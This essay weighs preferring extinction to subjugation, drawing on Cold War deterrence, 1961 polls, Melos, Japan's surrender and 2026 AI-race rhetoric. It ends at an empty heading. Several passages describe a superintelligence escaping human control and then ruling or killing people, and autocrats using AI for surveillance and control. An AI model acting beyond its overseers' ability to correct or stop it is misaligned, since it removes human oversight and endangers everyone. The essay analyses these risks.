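# Why people may prefer extinction to subjugation: nuclear deterrence and the risks of AI

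## What is the choice between extinction and subjugation?

The choice between extinction and subjugation is a problem in the ethics and strategy of war that has returned in arguments about artificial intelligence. The problem is to decide which would be worse if the only possible futures were the death of everyone and permanent rule by an enemy. Extinction means the death of all human beings. Subjugation means lasting rule over a people, or over all humanity, by a power they cannot remove. Losing a war or a trade dispute is not subjugation in this sense if the losers still have some way to reverse the result.

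The choice became a subject of public debate during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each built enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other. The slogan "better dead than red" expressed a preference for death over communist rule. AI has revived the debate. Some AI developers believe that AI could kill everyone, and some of them, like many politicians, fear what a rival would do with it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2023 that competitors might risk everyone's extinction rather than accept their own defeat.

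### A current example

At a Breitbart News event in Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) quotes him as adding that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports a warning from Bessent in nearly the same words, and *US to have 80 per cent of global computing power by 2028* (IANS, 2026) says he repeated it at a business school in Dallas. In June, he had already called a Chinese lead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026).

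These remarks do not mention extinction, but they bear on it indirectly because they treat defeat as the worst outcome. If nothing else matters once China leads, then even a higher chance of an AI catastrophe cannot count against staying ahead. Few people who talk this way would accept that conclusion if it were spelled out, and Bessent's later conduct suggests that he would not. In November he described a new US-China dialogue on advanced AI, in which the two governments would compare methods of testing models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. If Bessent thought that only the lead mattered, he would have little reason to compare safety methods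 with China.

President Donald Trump came closer to making the trade openly. According to The Straits Times, when he and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system in September, Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Preferring somewhat more speed to somewhat more caution is very different from preferring death to Chinese rule, though the same fear can contribute to both.

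The United States does not appear close to the defeat Bessent has in mind, judging by either his own figures or those of his critic Chris Hyams. Bessent said in Dallas that the United States held half of the world's computing power in 2025 and will hold 80 per cent by 2028, against 15 per cent for China. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who now campaigns for limits on AI, thinks the whole argument is a "self-serving con". In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and points out that the administration issuing the warnings had itself reopened sales of AI chips to China. Computing power is only one part of a lead, however, and a large advantage in it can shrink.

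### Subjugation by whom?

Bessent's remark leaves open what would happen to Americans if China won. Other politicians have been more definite. At another Breitbart event in March 2026, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana predicted that if the Chinese win the race "they'll seize the moment and dominate us" (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Exclusive*, 2026). Such domination would be subjugation by a rival state. It depends on what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. A state with this advantage could, for instance, disable its opponents' weapons or economies before they could respond.

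Much of what people say about "losing" to China falls short of subjugation. Senator Chris Coons, whom Elgan also quotes, warned of stronger Chinese weapons, more cyberattacks on American industry and long-term damage to the American economy. A country could suffer all of these and still govern itself. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in a paper on the US and China in 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern it. Most countries already live under rules that others shaped, though this may be galling and even dangerous. An argument for accepting grave risks needs the stronger claim that the winner would rule and that nobody could ever remove it.

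People could also be subjugated by rulers from their own country. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries about a "global totalitarian dictatorship" with access to everything that anyone does or says. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* discusses this passage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei lists four tools that an autocracy could use against its own citizens: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance by AI, propaganda fitted to each person over years, and strategic advice from AI. Dictators in the last century needed soldiers, informers and propagandists for such work, and some of them could refuse. A world government, a junta or a handful of executives could use the same tools. Amodei thinks China is the country most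 likely to overtake the United States in AI, and its surveillance state frightens him. He also considers AI companies the next tier of risk, though he finds it "somewhat awkward" to say so as a chief executive, because they control the data centres and the expertise, and some of them talk daily to tens or hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes this passage. Even if China loses the AI race, a small group on the winning side could therefore subjugate people.

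People could also be ruled by an AI system. The worry is that developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and lose control of it, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a post by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026. If developers build superintelligence without better alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it," he wrote. "If that happens then most people could die."

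The outcomes in Christiano's two sentences are closely related. A system that nobody can stop might govern people, kill them, or ignore them while using up what they live on. Only the first is subjugation. So when someone offers a choice between subjugation and extinction and the would-be ruler is an AI, both may belong to the same course of events, with no point at which anyone can choose between them.

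Which ruler a person fears matters in practice. Someone who fears Chinese rule has a reason to build AI faster, while someone who fears rule by an AI has a reason to build it more slowly, because haste leaves less time for alignment and testing. Someone who fears rule by a small group has to ask who in their own country would control the winning system, and what could stop that person from keeping it. A government that raced to avoid foreign rule and won by building an AI it could not control would still face subjugation, this time by the AI, or extinction.

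### Preferring, risking and threatening

People who say they would rather be "dead than red" may mean any of several things, and much of the confusion about the choice comes from treating these as the same.

Some people prefer extinction to subjugation. They are like a restaurant owner who would rather close for good than run her restaurant as a branch of the chain across the street, if she could have either outcome for certain. If there were no third possibility, they would let everyone die rather than let a tyrant rule humanity forever.

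Accepting some chance of extinction to avoid subjugation is a much weaker commitment than preferring extinction to subjugation. For example, a man who is going blind might agree to an operation that kills one patient in a hundred, but refuse it if it were certain to kill him. He prefers blindness to death, but he accepts a small chance of death for a large chance of being able to see.

People who would risk extinction to avoid subjugation do not necessarily prefer extinction to subjugation. Suppose life in freedom has a value of 1, extinction 0, and life under subjugation *s*. A gamble that ends in extinction with probability *p*, and in freedom otherwise, is worth 1 − *p* on average, so it is better than certain subjugation whenever *p* is less than 1 − *s*. Someone who thinks subjugation is bad but bearable, with *s* at 0.9, would accept a risk of extinction of up to 10 per cent to escape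 it. Only someone who puts *s* below zero would choose certain extinction over subjugation. Almost everyone thinks subjugation is worse than freedom, so almost everyone will accept some risk of extinction to avoid it.

No one in the AI debate faces certain subjugation either. If holding back brings a one-in-five chance of it, the person with *s* at 0.9 should accept no more than a 2 per cent risk of extinction, and even that assumes that racing ahead removes the danger of subjugation altogether. The acceptable risk depends heavily on how likely subjugation is, which is why claims about China's position matter so much to the argument.

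Threatening destruction to prevent both outcomes is also a separate case. Workers at a struggling factory may try to stop a pay cut by threatening a strike that would bankrupt the factory and put them out of work. They want neither the bankruptcy nor the cut, and if the threat works, they avoid both.

Nuclear deterrence has this form. Mutual assured destruction is a standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first, so neither gains by attacking. It depends on a second strike, which is retaliation by forces that survive the first attack, such as submarines at sea. The threat to retaliate must also be credible, meaning that the other side believes it would be carried out. A president can keep these forces ready while privately thinking that surrender would be better than a war that killed everyone, and deterrence can still work if the enemy believes, or fears,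 that the forces would be used.

The three everyday examples are imperfect analogies because the restaurant owner, the patient and the strikers mainly risk what is their own. Accepting a risk of human extinction means risking the lives of billions of people, most of whom have not been asked, including the subjects of the rival state.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

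Hubinger gave a personal estimate, and there is no established way to check such estimates, but his is not unusual. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 per cent when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, cites a later, larger survey in which the average answer was between 15 and 20 per cent, well above the median, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

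Such numbers are large in light of the arithmetic above. Suppose racing carried a 10 per cent risk of extinction that holding back would avoid, while holding back carried a 20 per cent risk of subjugation. A person would then choose to race only if they thought life under subjugation was worth no more than half as much as life in freedom.

Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said people who give such estimates go on building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon described colleagues who understood the danger and believed that no rival would behave as responsibly as they would. A company may run a risk of killing everyone because it thinks a careless rival would run a greater one. That motive doesn't concern subjugation, and none of these motives is a preference for extinction.

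Amodei's reasons also include subjugation. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and that too much haste would be reckless. He used to look for a middle way in careful competition, but he now thinks companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

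In October Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies selling shares list remote dangers out of legal caution, so the phrase alone proves little about what Anthropic's managers believe. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. He also found that Anthropic intends to admit outside evaluators on its own, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

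## What did people say and do when the choice was put to them?

During the Cold War, pollsters put the choice directly to ordinary people, and in Britain they used the wording of a slogan. Such slogans existed before nuclear weapons made them famous.

### The slogans

The folklorist Mac Barrick linked "better dead than red" to a saying from the North Frisian coast, *lewwer duad üs Slaav* ("better dead than a slave"). The German poet Detlev von Liliencron used it in *Pidder Lüng*, a ballad about a fisherman who refuses to pay his taxes. When the bailiff spits in the family's dinner, the fisherman holds the man's face in the hot kale until he suffocates. The bailiff's soldiers then kill the fisherman, so his fight for freedom ends only his own life and the bailiff's.

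The phrase "better dead than red" first appeared in English as a joke in 1930, when the American magazine *The Nation* mocked John Edgerton, a Tennessee businessman who made his workers pray every morning to keep "dangerous ideas" out of his factories. The magazine proposed the phrase as an epitaph for any workers who starved. The Nazis used the German version, *lieber tot als rot*, seriously. Nobody has established whether either use led to the American slogan of the 1950s.

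The opposite slogan, "better red than dead", must have been in use for a while before August 1958, when the *Oakland Tribune* declared that it had lost whatever appeal it once had. People often credit it to the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who defended the idea against the American philosopher Sidney Hook, but Russell attributed the phrase to West German peace campaigners. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, which Russell helped to found, adopted it.

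The French novelist Jean Giono, a pacifist, had made the same argument in 1937, when he said he would rather be a living German than a dead Frenchman. The Germans invaded three years later. Most of the French survived the occupation, as Giono had assumed a conquered people would, but the occupiers and their French collaborators deported about 75,000 Jews, nearly all of whom died.

Both slogans spread in the late 1950s because the Soviet Union was becoming able to destroy American cities. According to *Civil Defense*, an article on American shelter policy, "Red or dead" had not been a serious choice while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, and doubts set in around the time of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. *Civil Defense* was partly a reply to the former diplomat George Kennan, who had told an interviewer that it was better to be red than dead. It argued that Americans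 had so far managed to be neither red nor dead.

### The polls of 1961

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened to end Western access to West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. President Kennedy promised on television that America would meet force with greater force, and he asked Congress for money for fallout shelters. American Heritage's *When Bunkers Last In The Backyard Bloom—d* describes the fright that followed.

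That October, Gallup asked Americans to suppose they had to decide between "fighting an all-out nuclear war or living under communist rule". Eighty per cent said they would fight, 6 per cent chose communist rule, and 14 per cent had no opinion. The political scientist White gives the full question in *Seeing Red* and dates the poll to 19–24 October. An online museum exhibit, *Better Dead Than Red*, puts the share who preferred nuclear war at 82 per cent but names neither the pollster nor the question. That figure may come from another poll or from a copying error, so Gallup's is safer to quote.

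Americans had a very low opinion of communism. White reports that when Gallup asked people in 1954 to rate their feeling about it on a scale from plus 5 to minus 5, 94 per cent chose minus 5. But people can hate a system without thinking that life under it would be worthless, and Gallup did not ask about that.

Britons gave a very different answer in the same crisis. *Time* reported that when Britain's Gallup poll asked "Would you rather be Red than dead?", 31 per cent chose Red, 21 per cent chose nuclear war, and 48 per cent refused to answer. *Time*'s writer called the question loaded. The British pollsters asked about being dead, while the American pollsters asked about fighting. Wording can change answers a good deal, so it may explain some of the difference between the two countries. Britons also had more to fear from a nuclear war, because they lived on a small island within easy reach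 of Soviet bombers. Only 3 per cent thought they had a good chance of surviving an all-out nuclear war.

The refusals are the largest single result in the British poll. Some people may have had no view. Others may have been unwilling to tell a stranger that they would give in to the Russians, or may have thought the question too silly to answer. Many probably did not accept that the two options were the only ones. Other answers suggest this, since 81 per cent of Britons put their faith in a summit meeting and only one in eight thought Berlin worth a nuclear war. But those totals do not show how the people who refused this question answered the others.

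The refusals also leave it uncertain what most Britons preferred. Support for communist rule would have been 79 per cent if everyone who refused had privately leaned that way, and support for war would have been 69 per cent if they had all leaned towards war. In the American poll, by contrast, support for communist rule would have reached only 20 per cent even if every undecided person had chosen it.

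### Did respondents picture extinction?

Neither question mentioned human extinction, and many of the Americans who said they would fight expected the country to survive. In a Michigan State University survey of 3,514 adults, summarised in Gizmodo's *How Americans of the 1960s Really Felt About Nuclear Fallout Shelters*, 85 per cent disagreed that an attack would damage morale too badly for the country to rebuild. Seventy-nine per cent expected law and order to return after a little while.

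People were gloomier about their own survival. Some months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Gallup asked Americans to rate their chances of living through an all-out nuclear war. Five per cent thought their chances were very good, 37 per cent fifty-fifty, and 52 per cent poor, according to Lyons in *Facing Fear in America*.

Officials and magazines had encouraged the more hopeful view. Kennedy's civil defence director wanted every home to hear that nuclear war was survivable. American Heritage also quotes the Nobel laureate chemist Willard Libby, who estimated that 90 to 95 per cent of Americans could survive a Soviet attack if they had shelters. Libby told newspaper readers across the country about the shelter he had built in his garden for thirty dollars, but a brush fire later destroyed part of it.

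Ten years earlier people had been more hopeful still. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of what Americans believed and felt about nuclear war. In the early 1950s respondents talked about panic, food shortages and broken transport, problems that imply the country survives, and 68 per cent thought the military could at least prevent heavy damage. The share who rated their own chances of survival as poor then rose from about 40 per cent in the 1950s to about 70 per cent in the early 1980s. By then people expected complete annihilation, and one respondent's description began "Nobody left". If Gallup had repeated its 1961 question in 1983 with the same wording, respondents would have imagined a much worse war.

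Hopes of survival cannot explain all the answers, though. In two American polls, 80 per cent said they would fight and 52 per cent thought their own chances were poor. If opinion changed little between the polls, at least 32 per cent held both views. In Britain at least 18 per cent chose nuclear war without thinking they had a good chance of surviving it. These people were apparently willing to accept a high risk to their own lives, but the polls do not show that they were willing to let everyone die. A soldier who volunteers for a hopeless mission also risks his own life, but he expects his country to go on without him.

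According to *The Shadow Of Death*, a historical account of what Americans expected during the missile crisis, the common picture of nuclear war included mushroom clouds, an empty landscape and "perhaps even mankind's end". Many Americans nonetheless regarded such a war as an acceptable risk in the struggle against communism, an outlook that the historian Marc Trachtenberg calls "heroic". But in 1959 the critic Lewis Mumford compared people who thought this way to Captain Ahab in *Moby Dick*, whose pursuit of one whale kills him and almost all his crew.

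### Cuba, Vietnam and the back garden

The question became more practical less than a year after the American poll, when some Americans wanted to invade Cuba, where Fidel Castro's communist government was receiving Soviet arms. *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith, 2003) reports Gallup's findings from September 1962, a month before Kennedy announced that there were nuclear missiles on the island. Sixty-one per cent opposed sending American forces to help overthrow Castro, and 23 per cent were in favour. About half the public thought an invasion would probably bring all-out war with Russia, and of that half, 19 per cent wanted to invade and 69 per cent did not. Among people who thought a wider war unlikely, 36 per cent wanted to invade.

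So most people who expected a world war did not want to start one over Cuba. This is consistent with the 80 per cent, since a communist neighbour is much less bad than a communist ruler. People also had reasons other than fear of war for holding back, as 57 per cent of those who thought a wider war unlikely still opposed invading. Two-fifths of the public expected the Cubans to overthrow Castro themselves within two or three years.

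Americans were readier to accept a smaller risk of war. When Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba in October, he warned that a nuclear war could spread across the world and that even the winners would taste only ashes. Gallup interviewed 553 adults who had heard the speech, and 84 per cent approved of the blockade. Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even, but he did not tell the public.

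Americans were also less willing to keep fighting when the people at risk of communist rule were foreigners. White reports that in April 1971 Gallup asked Americans to choose between two ways to end the Vietnam War. Fifty-four per cent preferred a compromise settlement even if the communists might later take over South Vietnam, while 37 per cent wanted to fight on until a settlement could rule that out. The war had killed more than 50,000 Americans by then, and Gallup's question was not about nuclear war.

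Few Americans built shelters, though people who mean to fight a nuclear war might be expected to. Civil defence offices gave out 22 million copies of a government booklet on family shelters after Kennedy's Berlin speech, yet the Michigan State researchers found that only 1.4 per cent of Americans had a shelter in 1962. Two-thirds of their respondents thought shelters cost more than most families could afford. American Heritage gives some less obvious reasons. The water table in Elk Grove Village, Illinois, was too high for anyone to dig a dry hole, and many people came to think it immoral to build a shelter they would have to defend against their neighbours with a gun. An Omaha man told a reporter that there was no point in worrying because "we're all going to be dead in the first five minutes anyway".

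Inaction of this kind is consistent with several beliefs about nuclear war, including that nobody would survive one and that one would never happen. But it suggests that the answer to Gallup's question had little to do with any plan. Smith reports that even during the missile crisis, only about 4 per cent of 547 people interviewed in two Illinois communities had done anything to improve their safety or chances of survival.

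### What governments did

None of the people polled had the power to carry out the choice. A few governments have come closer to having that power, or have talked as if they had it.

In 416 BC Athens, then the strongest naval power in Greece, sent a fleet to the small neutral island of Melos and demanded that it submit and pay tribute. The historian Thucydides, who was in exile at the time, wrote up the negotiation as a dialogue and must have composed much of it himself. His Athenians point out that submission would save the Melians' lives and that Athens would profit from not having to destroy them. The Melians offer to stay neutral, and when the Athenians refuse, they trust in the gods and in help from Sparta. The Spartans never came, and after a siege of several months and some treachery inside the walls, the Melians surrendered. The Athenians killed all the grown men they captured and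 sold the women and children as slaves.

The Melian leaders accepted a risk of destruction in the hope of staying free, which is different from choosing destruction, and they misjudged the odds. They were a small group who ran the island and decided for everyone else. They kept the Athenian envoys away from the people, perhaps in case the people found them persuasive. About twelve years later, Athens lost its war with Sparta and its empire. By then the Spartan admiral Lysander had brought the surviving Melians home. If Melos had agreed to pay tribute, it would have outlasted the Athenian empire, though no one on the island could have known that.

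Japanese leaders used more extreme language. In the last year of the Second World War, propagandists called on "the hundred million", which included the empire's colonial subjects, to die together like a shattered jewel. The slogan had some force because many civilians on Saipan and Okinawa killed themselves and their families, often under pressure from soldiers. In June 1945 the government formally resolved to fight to the end.

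Japan surrendered in August 1945, after the Americans had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and the Soviet Union had declared war. Three of the six members of the supreme war council would accept the Allied terms if the emperor kept his position. The other three also wanted limits on any occupation, and wanted Japan to disarm its own forces and try its own war criminals. Even these hardliners were asking for better terms. Emperor Hirohito chose peace. In the surrender rescript, which he read over the radio on 15 August, he told his subjects that fighting on would lead to the "obliteration of the Japanese nation" and also to "the total extinction of human civilization", and he asked them to endure the unendurable.

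Taken literally, Hirohito's rescript chose subjugation over extinction. It also presented defeat as a service to mankind, and he never used the word "surrender". He did not accept full subjugation, since the Allies had promised that the Japanese people would eventually choose their own form of government. The occupation ended in 1952. Seven men had made the decision for some 70 million people in Japan. The outcome was also close. The night before the broadcast, officers who wanted to go on fighting seized the palace grounds and searched for the recording.

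The leaders of Czechoslovakia gave way much sooner. In August 1968 the Soviet Union and its allies invaded to end the reforms of Alexander Dubček, the Communist Party leader, who had promised "socialism with a human face". The party's ruling body condemned the invasion but told citizens and soldiers not to resist it by force, and the army stayed in its barracks. Civilians took down street signs to confuse the invaders, ran secret radio stations and argued with tank crews. Historians have counted 137 dead by the end of that year. About 2,500 Hungarians had died in 1956 in an unsuccessful fight against a Soviet invasion.

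Czechoslovakia's leaders could submit or fight a war they would lose, and neither would have wiped out the population. The Western powers, which could have turned the invasion into a world war, only protested. Communist rule lasted until 1989, most of a working life for someone who was thirty at the time of the invasion, and Soviet troops stayed until 1991. In January 1969 a student named Jan Palach gave his own life, as the fisherman in the ballad did, by setting himself on fire in Prague to rouse his fellow citizens from resignation.

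Castro was willing to risk many more lives. On the night of 26 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis, he expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours and wrote to Khrushchev. He argued that if the Americans invaded Cuba to occupy it, the Soviet Union must not let them use nuclear weapons first. He said such an invasion would be the moment to eliminate the danger for good, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be".

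Khrushchev had a way out that Castro did not know about. On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove US missiles from Turkey. Two days later he replied to Castro that a first strike would have started a thermonuclear world war in which Cuba would have burned. "We are not struggling against imperialism in order to die," he wrote. Castro answered that he had not asked the Soviet Union to be the aggressor, and that Cubans had known they would be annihilated in a nuclear war.

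Castro seems to have been ready to sacrifice Cuba, a country of about seven million people, if the United States was destroyed too. He described this as removing a danger to humanity, so he presumably did not expect humanity to end. But such a war would have killed people in dozens of countries that had no part in the quarrel. Nearly fifty years later he told an American journalist that it had not been worth it.

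In a documentary released in March 2018, Vladimir Putin said Russia would use nuclear weapons if its warning systems confirmed that missiles were headed for Russian territory. He conceded that the result would be a catastrophe for humanity, but said that as a citizen of Russia and its head of state, he had to ask why anyone would need a world without Russia in it.

Putin's remark sounds like a preference for general destruction over the destruction of his own country alone, though it isn't about subjugation. It was also a threat, made within days of unveiling new nuclear weapons and shortly before an election, and it was useful as a deterrent whether or not he meant it. If missiles were already falling on Russia, he could still choose not to fire back, which would save no Russians but might spare hundreds of millions of other people. He has never had to make that decision, so we can't check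 his words against his actions.

These five cases are a poor sample because they are famous. Many small states have paid tribute to stronger ones without anyone recording the arguments for doing so. None of the five governments faced a direct choice between human extinction and permanent rule by an enemy, so the cases don't show what a government would do if it did. Hirohito and Khrushchev, the two leaders who wrote about destruction on that scale and had an immediate decision to make, both accepted the terms they could get. Two leaders are not much evidence, particularly since if a leader had chosen extinction and had the weapons to cause it, nobody would have survived to record the decision.

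## How did nuclear deterrence make use of the willingness to be destroyed?

Hirohito and Khrushchev both backed away from general destruction when the decision was theirs. Yet for most of the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments relied for their safety on threatening to go through with it.

### From massive retaliation to mutual assured destruction

American leaders first adopted the threat partly to save money. In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, announced that the country would depend mainly on its capacity "to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". In the published text, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (Dulles, 1954), he complained that security was costing more than $50 billion a year. He argued that a government that tried to meet communist armies wherever they attacked would have to be ready to fight in both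 the Arctic and the tropics. He pointed out that towns relied on burglars' fear of punishment instead of posting an armed guard in every home.

The policy became famous as massive retaliation, but it was unclear what would trigger it. According to *Time*'s *Strategy*, Dulles soon told reporters that he had never promised to retaliate instantly and that the essential thing was to have the capacity. Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation*, a commentary from March 1954, describes officials' attempts to clarify the policy. Eisenhower said the doctrine was not new, and the military chiefs set out to explain it and "ended by explaining it away".

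At first, Americans risked little by making this threat, because in 1954 few Soviet bombers and no Soviet missiles could reach the United States. By 1960 that had changed. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, thought the threat was losing credibility. He predicted that within a few years the United States might be unwilling to accept a Soviet retaliatory blow "no matter what the provocation". Kahn compared this to signing a nonaggression treaty with almost 200 million American hostages to guarantee it. The Soviet Union could then increase pressure on West Berlin a little at a time, and nobody would believe an American threat to blow up the world over each small step.

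Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961, tried to make the threat less extreme. In *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (1962), he proposed that if Moscow attacked NATO, the United States should aim at enemy forces, not civilians. The speech caused an uproar, and he soon played the idea down. Later in the decade, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he made "assured destruction" one of two concepts for deciding what forces to build.

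McNamara explained "assured destruction" to the public in San Francisco in September 1967, in his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967). It meant a second strike that was sure to do any attacker unacceptable damage. He counted 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground launchers, 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He said a potential aggressor also had to believe that America's will to use its weapons was "in fact unwavering".

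The destruction became mutual as the Soviet Union also built forces that could survive a first strike. McNamara concluded that defences against missiles would make matters worse, because each side would respond to them by building more missiles. He explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit lunch in New Jersey in June 1967. A photograph caption in a National Security Archive collection (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences, in effect agreeing to leave their own populations exposed.

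### Why would an enemy believe the threat?

Suppose a Soviet first strike has destroyed most American cities and the president still has submarines at sea. If he fires their missiles, he will kill tens of millions of Russians, most of whom had no say in the attack. This will not bring back any Americans, and the extra fallout may kill some of the survivors. Kahn thought a president whose anger had cooled might see that revenge made less sense than "trying to make the best of a bad situation" (reprinted in Wohlstetter, 2010). The Soviet leaders could work this out before they attacked. If they were confident the president would be humane and sensible, his submarines would not deter them.

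The economist Thomas Schelling looked for an answer in ordinary bargaining, where people often gain by giving up their own freedom to choose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, he describes union leaders who stir up their members before a wage negotiation, so that they can truthfully tell management they would lose their jobs if they settled for less than the union demanded. Schelling calls this a commitment. American troops in Europe served a similar purpose. They could act as a trip wire, because a Soviet attack would involve the United States from the first day, whatever the president preferred.

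Troops can commit a president to a war but cannot make him fire the missiles. A commitment to certain retaliation can also go wrong if the enemy misunderstands it or has already made a commitment of his own that he can't get out of.

Schelling's second answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". If a man in a rowing boat says he will tip it over and drown you both unless you row, you probably won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, you may well pick up the oars, because he could drown you both without deciding to. In the same way, Soviet leaders who doubted that an American president would choose to destroy the world over Berlin could still be deterred from seizing it by the fear that, once shooting began, a false alarm or a panicking officer might start a war that neither government wanted.

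Schelling defines brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk of this kind. He describes the brink as a curved slope where anyone may slip, rather than a cliff edge from which someone must choose to jump. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba fits this definition, given the odds of war that he kept from the public.

Someone who practises brinkmanship both makes a threat and accepts a risk. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day. Each spin has a small, fixed chance of starting a total war, and nobody can switch the box off until the Russians comply. Whoever starts the box faces the same risk, so the daily chance must be small enough for them to bear until the Russians give in.

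Schelling thought that an uncertain threat of retaliation works only if the uncertainty comes from events that the government does not fully control. If a government says it might retaliate, depending on how it feels at the time, the enemy may guess that it would rather not.

NATO's public position was that it might use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war in Europe. McNamara's record suggests that the Soviet Union had reason to wonder whether NATO would do so. In 1983 he disclosed that he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and he believed they had accepted the advice.

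### Machines and letters

Kahn took the idea of a threat that is certain to be carried out to its limit to show what was wrong with it. In a passage from 1960 that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagines a device, costing perhaps $10 billion, whose only function is to destroy all human life. It sits deep underground, and a computer connects it to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets off the device. No president has to make the decision, so the Soviet Union can't hope that he will decide not to retaliate.

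Kahn also considered using the doomsday machine against lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and blow up the world if the computer detected a violation. He expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would conflict immediately, because the first paragraph of each would forbid the other side to build one.

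His main objection was that nobody could control it. Deterrence might fail through a coding error or an enemy's mistake, and the machine would then kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to step in. Putting a human in charge of the switch did not satisfy him either, since no government would spend billions to give a few people that power over the whole world.

Kahn believed that most decision-makers would accept near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack rather than buy a doomsday machine, which would make the destruction of humanity automatic. He had once worried that some colonel would hear about the device and draw up an official requirement for one, but he found almost everyone against it. This was only his impression from talking to a great many officers and officials, but it is striking because these people spent their careers on nuclear threats.

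Stanley Kubrick borrowed the machine for his 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. Daniel Ellsberg, who had drafted nuclear war plans for McNamara, points out that the Soviet leader in the film installs his machine before telling anyone about it, and that a rogue American commander then sends a bomber that sets it off.

Twenty years later the Soviet Union did something similar with Perimeter, a system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. It went into service in the mid-1980s. In a crisis the leaders could switch it on. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, authority to fire would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet engineers had considered a fully automatic version, but the system that entered service still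 required those officers to launch the rockets.

Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter anyone, and the American public learned of it only in the 1990s. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system, later explained that it was partly for the Soviet leaders' own benefit. If they knew that someone would retaliate even after their deaths, they could wait when a warning came in instead of firing at once on evidence that might be false. Perimeter thus made retaliation more certain, and it may also have reduced the risk of an accidental first strike.

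Each new British prime minister writes the same letter by hand to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, who opens it only if an attack has destroyed the government. In it, the prime minister reportedly tells the commander to do one of four things: retaliate, not retaliate, use his own judgement or put himself under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

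Few people know what any prime minister has written. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later said that he would have given the order if he had felt it necessary, but could never have forgiven himself. In 2016 an MP asked Theresa May whether she would authorise a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and she answered "Yes". She might have given that answer whatever her letter contained, since a deterrent is less effective if the prime minister rules out using it. An enemy would still have to consider that she might have meant it.

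### How much doubt is enough?

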